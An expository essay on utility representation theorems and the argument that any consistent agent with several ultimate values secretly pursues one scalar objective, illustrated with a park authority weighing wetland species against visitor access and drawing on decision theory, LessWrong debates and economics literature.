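# Representation theorems and the claim that every consistent pluralist agent has a hidden scalar objective

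## What a utility representation theorem proves

A utility representation theorem proves that if an agent's ranking of its options meets certain conditions, some numerical function assigns higher numbers to the options it ranks higher. The best-known example is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In their theorem, the function's value for a gamble is the average of its values for the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An agent whose preferences meet their conditions therefore ranks its options as if it aimed to maximise the expected amount of one quantity.

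The scalar claim is that an agent which professes several ultimate values, and chooses consistently, really pursues a single quantity, called its scalar objective. Some people draw this conclusion from a utility representation theorem. The theorem contains no statement about what an agent pursues, so whether it supports the claim depends on exactly what it assumes and proves.

### Preferences, lotteries and values

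Older theories of choice started with a quantity, such as money or utility. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces these theories from Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at its expected sum of money, to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced the money with the "utility" of a person's total wealth. Bernoulli proposed a logarithm for this utility, so that an extra coin matters less to someone already rich. Extending such a rule to other goods, or to people with different tastes, required knowing the utilities first, and it is far from clear that introspection supplies them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from preferences between pairs of options and asked when those preferences determine a utility function.

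The agent's options are lotteries. An outcome is one way things may turn out, and a lottery gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. The prize in a lottery may be another lottery, in which case the probabilities multiply. The agent's preference relation is its ranking of lotteries, pair by pair, and L ≿ M means that the agent ranks L at least as high as M. If L ≿ M but not M ≿ L, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If both hold, it is indifferent, written L ~ M.

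Suppose a park authority cares about wetland species and visitor access, and has three plans for a marsh. Plan A keeps the wetland and builds no path. Plan B puts a boardwalk through it. Plan C builds a road that destroys the wetland. The authority ranks A above B and B above C. It also has views about gambles among the three, such as a planning inquiry that will end in A with probability 0.7 and in C with probability 0.3.

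An authority like this looks like a value pluralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines monists as holding that there is only one ultimate value, and pluralists as holding that there are several, none reducible to another or to a "supervalue" behind them all. They disagree about the most basic level, since almost everyone accepts that many different things are valuable. A monist can value friendship, knowledge and marshes, provided that each is valuable because of the same underlying thing. A monist can even advise people to deliberate as if there were several values, if that tends to work better. So the park authority is a pluralist in the relevant sense only if species and access both matter to it in their own right, and not because each adds to, say, human well-being. Blum notes that monism has predominated through most of the history of philosophy,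 though only a few contemporary authors defend it.

### Why the theorem needs lotteries

If an agent ranks plan A above B and B above C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and −5. Such numbers exist for any finite set of options if the agent can compare every pair and its comparisons never run in a circle. They are called ordinal because they represent only the order of the options.

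Ordinal utilities cannot be averaged to rank gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even gambles. The prizes in the first have ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and those in the second have 0 and 5, so the first gamble averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order, so the new numbers represent the agent's ranking of the prizes equally well, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5. Averaging makes sense only if the distances between the numbers are meaningful. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern after him, derived those distances from the agent's own attitude to risk. Given three prizes, they looked for the gamble between the best and the worst that the agent considers exactly as good as the middle one.

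### The four axioms

Below, pL + (1 − p)N stands for the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. (The plus sign joins the branches of a gamble. It does not add up values.) The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, or vNM axioms, are these:

- Completeness. For any lotteries L and M, L ≿ M or M ≿ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity. If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
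- Continuity. If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then for some probability p between 0 and 1 inclusive, pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Between something better and something worse there is always a gamble that exactly matches the thing in the middle.
- Independence. For any L, M and N, and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison never changes its result.

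Continuity implies that the park authority would accept some small risk of the road to get A instead of B. The encyclopedia's decision-theory entry points out that people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though they often balk at staking their lives against ten dollars.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) motivates the independence axiom with a two-stage example. A coin has been tossed, but the agent hasn't seen the result. If it landed heads, the agent gets N whatever it chooses. If it landed tails, the agent gets L or M, according to its choice, and it prefers L. It therefore seems reasonable for the agent to choose L before seeing the coin.

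Each of the four has critics, whose objections come up with the pluralists who break an axiom.

The "only if" half of independence, or backward half, is easy to overlook, and some statements of the axiom, including the encyclopedia's, give only the forward half, which is too weak to guarantee an expected utility representation. For example, an authority that ranks only lotteries over A and C might consider every lottery with some chance of A equally good, however small the chance, and better than C for certain. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and the forward half of independence. But no expected utility function can represent it, because any such function that puts A above C also puts A for certain above an even chance of A or C. The backward half rules this ranking out. The authority is indifferent between an even mixture of C with A and an even mixture of A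 with A, which is simply A, so the backward half would require it to rank C as high as A, and it doesn't.

With the axioms in that form the theorem runs as follows. Take a finite, non-empty set of outcomes and a preference relation over all the lotteries on them. The relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that for all lotteries L and M

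L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L), the expected utility of L, is the sum over outcomes x of the probability that L gives x, multiplied by u(x). This u is the representing utility function.

The converse, that preferences represented by expected utility satisfy all four axioms, is easier to prove. The preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of the real numbers is. Continuity holds because the expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N changes linearly from that of N to that of L as p goes from 0 to 1, and so takes every value in between. Independence holds because a shared N adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison and cancels. An agent that violates any of the axioms therefore has no utility function that represents its preferences in this way.

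Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, prove both directions in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked every line, and the statement above follows theirs. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a proof in another proof assistant, Lean, and also covers how far the function is unique. Li's continuity axiom needs to be corrected before anyone reuses it. It requires that whenever p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, some genuine mixture of p and r is strictly better than q. If q is p itself, a mixture of p with something worse has to be better than p, which independence forbids. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries therefore meets Li's axioms as printed. Changing the condition to p ≻ q ≻ r would fix this. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but a reader still has to judge whether they are the intended ones.

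### Building the function

The proof of the harder half builds u from the preferences, and each step draws on particular axioms.

Completeness and transitivity imply that a finite set of outcomes has a best member and a worst. For the park authority, these are A and C. Independence then implies that no lottery is better than getting the best outcome for certain or worse than getting the worst for certain. If the agent is indifferent between the best and worst outcomes, it is indifferent between all lotteries, so any constant function represents its preferences and the proof is complete. Otherwise, we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

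The next step is to show that a bigger chance of the best outcome is always strictly better. The proof uses independence twice, even though the claim seems obvious. Suppose lottery L gives a 0.8 chance of A and a second lottery gives a 0.4 chance, with C as the alternative in both. Since A ≻ C, independence preserves the preference when the same share of C is mixed into each, so L ≻ C. The second lottery is an even mixture of L and C, and L is an even mixture of L and itself. These mixtures differ only in that one has C where the other has L, so by independence L is preferred to the second lottery. The same two steps work for any pair of probabilities.

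Continuity implies that for each remaining outcome, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. There is only one such p, because a second would make two different lotteries equally good, which the previous step rules out. This p becomes the outcome's utility. For example, if the park authority is indifferent between the boardwalk and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3, then u(B) = 0.7.

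The last step is to show that averages of these numbers rank every lottery correctly. Take a lottery M that gives A at 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.3. Independence lets the authority replace the B in M with the gamble it considers equally good, without making M better or worse. M then contains only A and C, and the total chance of A is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. The expected utility of M is the same sum, 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility. By transitivity, the original lotteries rank in the same order as the reduced ones. The authority therefore prefers the boardwalk (0.7) to M (0.55), and M to an even chance of A or C (0.5).

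This construction uses only the authority's ranking of gambles over whole plans. It doesn't use species counts, visitor numbers, or the authority's reasons for the ranking.

### What the numbers mean

The values 1 and 0 for the two ends were arbitrary. Suppose v is another function whose expected values represent the same preferences, with v(A) = 5 and v(C) = 1. Given the authority's indifference, v(B) must be 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. Any such v equals a·u + b, for some positive number a and some number b. This is what uniqueness up to a positive affine transformation means, and the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way.

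Changing the scale does not change the ratios of differences. The difference between A and B is 0.3 on the first scale and 1.2 on the second, while the difference between B and C is 0.7 on the first and 2.8 on the second. The ratio is 3 to 7 on both scales, and it comes directly from the odds at which the authority was indifferent. In this sense, the authority's preferences do determine that the boardwalk is closer to the untouched marsh than to the road.

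The zero and the unit, however, are conventions. Buchak does not count facts that depend on them, such as where the zero point lies, as "real" facts about the agent's utilities. It makes no sense to ask whether the road has positive utility for the authority, or whether A is twice as good as B. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines two people who share every preference over a set of holidays, gambles included. The same utility function represents both, even though the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other.

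Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation one may legitimately calculate. The uniqueness result also holds only among functions whose expected values match the agent's preferences. Other numerical forms fit the same preferences, which matters when asking what drives the agent.

### Dropping the lotteries, or the probabilities

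Gérard Debreu's theorem of 1954 does not use lotteries. It deals with options that vary smoothly, such as every combination of hectares of marsh and metres of path, which are too numerous to list from best to worst. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) calls a complete and transitive relation over such bundles continuous if, whenever each bundle in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its partner in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. It states that a continuous utility function represents the relation exactly when the relation is continuous in this sense. An authority that ranks plans by hectares, and looks at the path only to break ties, fails the condition. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, have built a continuous function of this general kind in Lean. Without lotteries,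 the numbers are ordinal again. Any strictly increasing transformation of them represents the relation equally well, so, as *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023) points out, they don't measure how intense a preference is.

Leonard Savage's theorem, also from 1954, covers gambles whose probabilities are not given, such as the park authority's gamble on a drought. The options are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the authority builds the boardwalk, for example, the marsh thrives if the decade is wet and dries out if it is not. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there is a utility function, unique in the same sense as before, and exactly one probability function such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The probabilities are derived from preferences about which states a prize should depend on. If the authority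 would rather have a grant depend on a wet decade than on a dry one, and the grant is worth the same to it in both, it treats the wet decade as more likely. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of independence. It says that states in which two acts have the same outcome are irrelevant to the choice between them. The agent also has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts nobody could perform. The encyclopedia's example is an act that produces a miserable wet stroll whether it is rainy or sunny.

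### What goes in

All of these theorems start from a very large set of preferences. Even with only three outcomes there are uncountably many lotteries, and the vNM axioms apply to a ranking of every one of them against every other. According to *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), the interesting part of the vNM theorem is that one number per outcome encodes this whole ranking. For the park authority, once A and C have their numbers, giving B a utility of 0.7 determines the rest. But a single inconsistent preference can make the representation impossible. Suppose the authority, with its other preferences as described, also preferred an even chance of B or C (expected utility 0.35) to a 0.4 chance of A with C otherwise (expected utility 0.4). Then no utility function would fit all its preferences.

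A record of behaviour contains much less information than a full set of preferences over lotteries. Suppose the authority's files show that it once chose the boardwalk over the road, and once turned down an even gamble between A and C to keep B. If its preferences satisfied the axioms and these choices expressed them, u(B) is at least 0.5. Every value from 0.5 to 1 fits the files equally well, and nothing in them shows that the authority had settled views about lotteries it was never offered. Fitting a utility function to past choices is a separate exercise from applying the theorem, and has its own problems.

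How much the axioms demand also depends on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" approach popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose, so completeness holds automatically because the agent has to pick something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. On that view, an agent may well have made no judgement about some pairs of options. Under both readings, the theorem's input includes what the agent would choose or judge in situations that will never arise.

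The theorem also takes as its input a preference relation held at a single time. An authority that ranks A first in March and B first in April violates no axiom. It has had two preference relations, each represented by its own utility function, and the theorem does not connect them.

The theorem can cover behavior over time if each outcome is a whole history. The four vNM axioms then give one number for each complete history, but they don't determine whether that number builds up step by step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh examine this for agents that make a sequence of decisions. The four axioms alone permit any ranking of complete histories. An agent might want one ending if it arrived by the first route and the opposite ending if it arrived by the second, so it would have to consult its past before every step. Further axioms are needed to get closer to the running total of rewards used in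 reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical feedback. If the agent's ranking of possible futures never depends on how it reached its present state, then each step contributes a reward and also multiplies the value of whatever follows. A plain sum of rewards requires a still stronger condition.

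## The argument that a consistent pluralist pursues one quantity

In its strongest form, the argument for the scalar claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent chooses consistently, its preferences satisfy the vNM axioms.
2. If its preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, one utility function represents them, apart from the choice of zero and unit.
3. That function fixes every trade-off between the things the agent says it values.
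4. Given the function, the claim that the agent has several ultimate values explains nothing more about its choices.
5. So the agent pursues one quantity, and its "several values" are ways of getting more of it.

Only premise 2 is a theorem. Premise 3 follows from it if the outcomes include enough detail. Suppose each of the park authority's outcomes specifies how many hectares of marsh survive and how many visits the marsh gets in a year. If u is the same for 40 hectares with 10,000 visits as for 39 hectares with 10,600, the authority will give up the fortieth hectare for more than 600 extra visits, but not for fewer. The rate may be different when only ten hectares are left, but u also covers that case and every gamble over hectares and visits. It therefore fixes how the authority resolves every conflict between species and access.

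Premise 4 is an appeal to parsimony. A second authority whose staff care only about a score that happens to be u would make the same choice as the first authority in every situation. Anyone who thinks that the first authority has two ultimate values and the second has one must therefore believe in a difference that no choice could reveal. Something must also decide between species and access when they conflict, and if the decision always agrees with u, then u may seem to measure what the authority cares about most.

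### Yudkowsky's case for consistent utilities

Premise 1 needs an argument, because an agent can break the vNM axioms without contradicting itself. The usual argument is that such an agent wastes something it wants. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) collects statements of this argument and rejects it. According to one statement, any system that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner", meaning it could have had more of one thing without having less of another.

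Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes the case through examples. Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million, wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, no price per life fits his choices, since the transplant implies a price of at least $1,000,000 and the refusal implies one of at most about $33,000. He could have bought the machine instead, saved two more lives and kept $900,000. If Robert wastes no lives, then, he chooses like someone with a fixed price for a life. (The fit is looser when an option costs more than he has left.)

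Robert has one aim, so he isn't a pluralist. Yudkowsky's fruit trader, Alice, is closer to one, because she wants both apples and oranges. She starts with eight apples and one orange, and trades the eight apples for two more oranges. Then she trades one orange for two apples, and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Again, no single exchange rate fits her trades, because she values an orange at four apples or more in the first trade and at two or fewer in the second.

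Yudkowsky then argues that if an agent trades every pair of goods at consistent rates, we may as well "factor out an abstract unit", which he calls the utilon, and measure the value of everything in it. He argues that if an agent's trades waste nothing it wants, an observer can treat it as assigning a consistent numerical utility to each thing it wants. He uses money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an inconsistent agent poorer, to extend the argument to gambles.

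In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. As far as he understands, the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which concerns rules for making decisions based on observations.

Yudkowsky also declines to draw the conclusion in step 5. "Utility isn't a solid thing, a separate thing," he writes, adding that anyone could instead price everything in seconds of watching a cat chase a laser pointer. He says he has not proved that people should pursue utility instead of the things they wanted, or that Robert has a dollar figure in his head. Suppose Robert accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between. A price of $510,000 then fits his behaviour as well as $590,000 does. Yudkowsky's essay therefore supports at most the first three premises,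 and anyone who accepts step 5 needs premise 4 to reach it.

### Four meanings of the conclusion

"The agent pursues one quantity" could mean at least four things:

- Description. One function ranks the agent's options in the same order as the agent does.
- Value. Only one thing matters ultimately to the agent, as value monists hold.
- Cause. One quantity drives the agent's choices. An agent of this kind has a scalar objective in the full sense.
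- Prediction. The function that matches the agent's choices so far will also match its choices in new situations.

Given premise 1, the vNM theorem establishes the description. Any of the other three claims can be false even when the description is true.

Suppose three officials with different priorities bargain over every plan for the marsh, and their choices happen to satisfy the axioms. A single function describes the authority's choices, but nobody there calculates it, and the choices result from bargaining. If the authority instead adds points for species to points for access and adopts the plan with the highest total, the score does determine its choices. The officials may still care about species and access for their own sake and treat the total only as a way to compare plans. A third authority might care only about human well-being but decide by a handful of rules of thumb, because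 well-being is hard to measure. It has one ultimate value, but no single quantity determines its choices. Prediction can also fail because a function fitted to paths and boardwalks may have no entry for a floating visitor centre, or because officials change their minds.

Arguments about advanced AI often go beyond the claim that a function describes an agent's choices. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs one that begins with coherent choices and ends with AI systems that consistently pursue goals. One of its steps is that "Maximizing EU [expected utility] is pretty much the same as being goal-directed". If "maximizing" means only that a function describes the choices, this step needs its own argument.

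### A theorem that starts from several values

The vNM theorem starts from a ranking and contains no separate values. Another theorem starts from several values and arrives at a weighted sum of them, so it seems closer to what the scalar claim needs. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described it on the forum LessWrong, and another contributor, Nisan, restated it in *A fungibility theorem*. (Goods are fungible if one can stand in for another.)

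In this theorem the agent chooses a policy, which specifies what it will do after every sequence of observations it might make. Each value i assigns to each policy p a number vᵢ(p), the expected amount of that value if the agent follows p. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives more of one value without giving less of another. The theorem assumes that policies can be mixed. For any policies p and q, and any share t between 0 and 1, there has to be a policy r such that

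vᵢ(r) = t·vᵢ(p) + (1 − t)·vᵢ(q) for every value i.

This is easy to arrange, since the agent can toss a suitably weighted coin and follow p or q accordingly. Given this assumption, for every Pareto-optimal policy there are weights c₁, …, cₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that the policy maximises

c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ.

In other words, linear aggregation with the right weights gives that policy the top score.

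Nisan's *Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013) is geometrical, and two values are enough to show the idea. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected amounts of the two values. Because policies can be mixed, every point on the straight line between two policies is also a policy, so the points form a convex shape, one without dents. Take a Pareto-optimal policy p, and consider the quadrant above and to the right of it, where there is at least as much of both values. The only point the two shapes share is p. Since both are convex, a straight line through p separates them. (With more values the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane, and the result used here is called the separating hyperplane theorem.)

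Some weighted sum of the two values is constant along this line, and we can choose the signs of the weights so that the sum is higher on the quadrant's side. Neither weight can then be negative, because otherwise a point far enough to the right, or far enough up, in the quadrant would have a lower sum than p. The policies all lie on the other side of the line, so none has a higher sum than p.

Economists use the same geometry for societies, with people in place of values. *Pareto Optimality and Planner's Problem* (2018), a set of lecture notes, uses separating hyperplanes to derive weighted sums of individuals' utilities. Nisan also considers the proof basically the same as that of the complete class theorem, which is the theorem Yudkowsky had in mind. The proof covers only finite lists of values. It also doesn't guarantee that a Pareto-optimal policy exists, although one exists if the set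 of points is closed and bounded.

The theorem depends on mixing. Suppose the park authority has three plans, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on species and access. Without mixing, (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal, but no weights rank it first, because the plan that scores 10 on the more heavily weighted value has a higher total (with equal weights, both extreme plans do). If the authority may toss a coin between the two extreme plans, it can get an expected 5 on each value. Then (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal, and the theorem no longer requires that some weights rank it first.

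Nisan's argument applies to someone who cares about their own welfare, their family's, the survival of civilisation and the welfare of all mammals, but who doesn't maximise any weighted sum of these. By the theorem, some other policy would give them more of at least one without giving them less of the others. Nisan argues that they therefore have reason to pick suitable weights and stick to them. The ratio of two weights is then the rate at which to exchange one value for another. This is advice for people who are not yet maximising anything, and it doesn't show that they already had a single objective.

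The advice also applies only to agents that care about expected amounts. One commenter on Nisan's post imagined someone who needs both food and water to survive and can have either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each. A weighted sum of food and water is higher for the 1,000 units, but the person would die after a day instead of surviving for more than 100. Nisan replied that the theorem doesn't apply to this person. It covers only agents that want more expected food whenever expected water stays the same. With three units of water and no food, this person would presumably prefer three units of food for certain to an even chance of seven or none, although the gamble has more expected food. The exchange ended with a comment that ordinary values, such as one's own happiness and everyone's total happiness, probably don't satisfy the theorem's condition.

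### Weights that change with the options

Each Pareto-optimal policy has its weights, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the same weights will work in every situation. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, made this objection in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*. Dai treats a decision procedure as a function from a set of available options to a choice. A procedure could return a Pareto-optimal choice from every set and still need different weights for different sets, in which case no single weighted sum would reproduce it.

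A rule that maximises a product can imply different weights when the budget changes. Let x be a plan's score for species and y its score for access, and suppose the authority always adopts the plan with the largest x times y. One year its budget allows any plan with x + y = 10. The product, x(10 − x), is largest when x is 5, so the authority picks (5, 5). If a weighted sum reaches its maximum partway along a straight line, it must be constant along the whole line, so the implied weights are 1:1. The next year access costs twice as much, and the budget allows any plan with x + 2y = 10. The product, (10 − 2y)y, is largest when y is 2.5, so the authority picks (5, 2.5), and the implied weights are 1:2.

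Neither pair of weights would lead to the authority's choice in the other year. Weights of 1:1 would lead to (10, 0) in the second year, and weights of 1:2 would lead to (0, 10) in the first. Even in its own year, each pair gives every plan on the line the same total, so it doesn't single out the plan the authority chose.

The product rule is still consistent, because the product is a single function that ranks every plan. The example rules out only a fixed set of weights. Whether the authority also has a vNM utility function depends on how it treats gambles.

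If the authority maximises the expected product of its two values, x and y, its preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, and x times y is a utility function that represents them. It prefers (4, 4) for certain, with a product of 16, to a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), where the product is 0 either way. The toss has a higher expected amount of both values, 5 rather than 4, so this authority fails Nisan's condition.

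Suppose instead that it multiplies the expected amounts. It scores the coin toss at 5 × 5 = 25 and prefers it. Its choices are Pareto-optimal in Nisan's sense, but they violate independence, because (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good and an even mixture of them is better than either. The Nash bargaining solution, which Dai mentions, works this way, maximising the product of two parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. An authority that uses a product therefore has either a single utility function that isn't a weighted sum, or no vNM utility function.

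Another participant in the discussion argued that any rule other than a weighted sum introduces a new value, and that introducing one is probably a mistake. The product rule does introduce a concern for balance between species and access, but an authority might well endorse that concern, in which case introducing it isn't a mistake.

Nisan replied to Dai that an agent with probabilities for the situations it will face can treat its whole future as one choice. Suppose the two budgets are equally likely. If the authority waits to see its budget and then applies the product rule, it gets on average 5 for species and 3.75 for access. If it instead commits in advance to (0, 10) under the first budget, when access is cheap, and (10, 0) under the second, it averages 5 for each. Fixed weights of 2:3 produce exactly this policy. So if only the averages matter, applying the product rule to each budget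 separately is worse. But an authority that has one marsh and will face one of these budgets once may reasonably want some species and some access under either budget.

Dai answered that the weights now depend on the probabilities. Suppose the authority commits in advance to whichever policy has the largest product of average amounts. The implied weights are 1:1 if it gives the first budget a probability of 90% and 1:2 if it gives the second budget 90%, so they reflect what the authority expects as well as what it values.

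Dai also asked what the weights are for. An agent could find its preferred option by bargaining among its values, work out which weights would have led to that option, and give them to a maximiser, but the maximiser would only return the option the agent had already found. Nisan later attributed part of the disagreement to the fact that an agent whose policy happens to maximise a function need not calculate expected values. In that case, the weighted sum describes the agent's policy but does not cause it.

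### The dispute over multiple utilities in economics

Economists had argued over a similar question in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* between 1986 and 1993. The standard way to account for moral action is to add the moral good to the list of things that give people utility. Etzioni (1986), in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception*, proposed instead that people pursue at least two sources of value, pleasure and morality, and that neither reduces to the other. He wanted to separate the sense of having done one's duty from every other satisfaction. He expected critics to object that two utilities would soon become many, and that theorists would then look for a common denominator and end up with one overarching utility again, but he argued that this worry was unfounded. Minkler (1997), in *The Problem with Utility*, took Etzioni's complaint to be that a single utility leaves out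 the conflict people face when an act is pleasant but wrong.

Brennan (1989), in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, described the appeal of what he called the single utility assumption, which is that a person can compare all the available actions (the completeness axiom). He thought it would be hard to understand what choosing means without this assumption. Economists' idea of efficiency also depends on it, since we can understand a change as making someone better off only if we can compare their situation before and after.

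Brennan's assumption and Etzioni's thesis are compatible as stated, because the assumption is about how an agent ranks actions and the thesis is about what the ranking is based on. Someone could rank every action by weighing pleasure against duty while caring about each for its own sake. Lutz defended multiple utilities in a comment on Brennan, *The Utility of Multiple Utility* (1993), and Brennan rejected them in his reply, *The Futility of Multiple Utility* (1993). Minkler cites Lutz alongside Etzioni for the proposal to model moral preferences and pleasure preferences separately.

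Isaac (1997), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, builds on Brennan's criticism. A theory that predicts choices has to state how people resolve conflicting motives. Etzioni wrote in a later book that people "seek a balance between their moral commitments and their pleasures". If he specifies where that balance falls, and it falls consistently, an economist can write it as a function that people maximise. Isaac is willing to call this a balancing function. He adds that Etzioni himself accepts that people are less likely to keep a moral commitment when doing so means giving up a lot, which is the kind of trade-off a utility function represents.

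This is a good argument for the description, and Isaac doesn't take it much further. He uses "formal commensurability" to mean only that an observer could represent someone's behaviour in this way afterwards, not that the person calculates in common units. He also denies that people's moral desires are selfish just because they are their own. He treats whether people resolve their conflicts consistently as an empirical question. Someone might have a coherent moral theory and a clear view of their own interests but no principle for choosing between the two, and Isaac doesn't think that person is necessarily irrational.

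Isaac also gives a reason to doubt premise 4. He argues that maximisation yields no predictions without claims about what people want. In the United States, news about labour practices has shifted the demand for beer, fruit and newspapers. A utility function defined only over quantities of goods would not capture this. Defenders of premise 4 can answer that a function over fully described outcomes would include the labour practices, but an economist has to know that buyers care about workers as well as beer before writing that function. Similarly, a "taste for tipping" explains only the tips in restaurants that the customer will never visit again, whereas a concern for fair exchange also explains much other behaviour. The separate values help to explain why one function fits and not another.

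Minkler was dissatisfied with both camps. He wrote that nobody had produced an adequate model with several utilities, and that people in such a model would still do good only to raise their own utility. In his alternative, a person first carries out any commitment that applies, then maximises utility with the remaining income. Someone with an income of 100 who has committed 20 to another person's food spends the other 80 on themselves, and would give the 20 even if it lowered their utility. Someone with the same income but no such commitment also gives 20 and keeps 80, because they strongly prefer that the other person have the food. An observer who saw only their accounts could fit the same utility function to both.

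## Pluralists who break one of the axioms

Premise 1 of the argument for the scalar claim is that an agent that chooses consistently satisfies the vNM axioms. Pluralism itself may give an agent reasons to break them. The park authority may find some plans impossible to compare, which violates completeness. It may refuse to trade any chance of saving the marsh for a boardwalk, which violates continuity. Or it may want to toss a coin between species and access so that each has a chance, which violates independence. The premise holds only if all these attitudes are mistakes.

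### Plans the authority cannot compare

Suppose the officials give every plan a score x for species and a score y for access. They are sure that a point of species is worth between half a point and two points of access, but they can't settle on a rate. They could then compare plans using two functions, 2x + y and x + 2y, and prefer one plan to another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. The plan (6, 2) scores 14 and 10, and the plan (2, 6) scores 10 and 14, so they prefer neither.

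This is different from indifference. With one more point of access, the plan (6, 2) becomes (6, 3), which scores 15 and 12. The officials prefer it to (6, 2), but they still don't prefer it to (2, 6). If they had been indifferent between the original plans, they would have to prefer (6, 3) to (2, 6) by transitivity. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the relation it reveals a preferential gap.

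Having several values doesn't by itself create gaps. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) stresses that incommensurability, its term for such gaps, is a relation among options, not objectives, so an agent with many objectives may still be able to compare every pair of options. The lack of a common unit doesn't create gaps either. Chang, in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, points out that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. She doubts that any options are truly incomparable, and suggests that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Such options would still violate the completeness axiom, which recognises only the other three relations.

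The officials' method generalises. A set U of utility functions represents an agent's preferences if, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U,

with the expected utility calculated separately for each u. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, study when such a set exists. Their results imply that for finitely many outcomes, transitivity, independence and a suitable continuity axiom are enough. (They also assume that every lottery is at least as good as itself, which completeness would otherwise guarantee.) The vNM version of continuity is too strong here, because it demands a gamble exactly as good as the option in the middle, and the gamble that matches it on one function usually won't match it on another. The replacement is that if mixing any amount of L into M, however small,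 gives something better than N, then M is at least as good as N.

In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found necessary and sufficient conditions for the case where the outcomes form a compact metric space, as *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) recounts. This case includes many infinite sets of outcomes, such as every combination of up to 100 hectares and 50,000 visits.

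Robert Aumann gave a weaker kind of representation in 1962, with a single function that assigns higher expected utility to whatever the agent strictly prefers. An option with higher expected utility need not be one the agent prefers. For the officials, x + y is such a function, but it scores (6, 3) at 9 and (2, 6) at 8 although they have no preference between the two. An observer who relied on it would wrongly predict that they prefer (6, 3). Aumann wrote that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", and von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about it, as McCarthy and colleagues note.

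Premise 3 of the argument, that one function fixes every trade-off, fails for these officials. They will give up a point of species for more than two points of access and refuse to for less than half a point, but between those rates they have no settled view. The set of functions is not a list of their values, because adding 3x + 3y, the sum of the first two functions, would not change their preferences between plans. Any plan that does at least as well on both functions also does at least as well on their sum.

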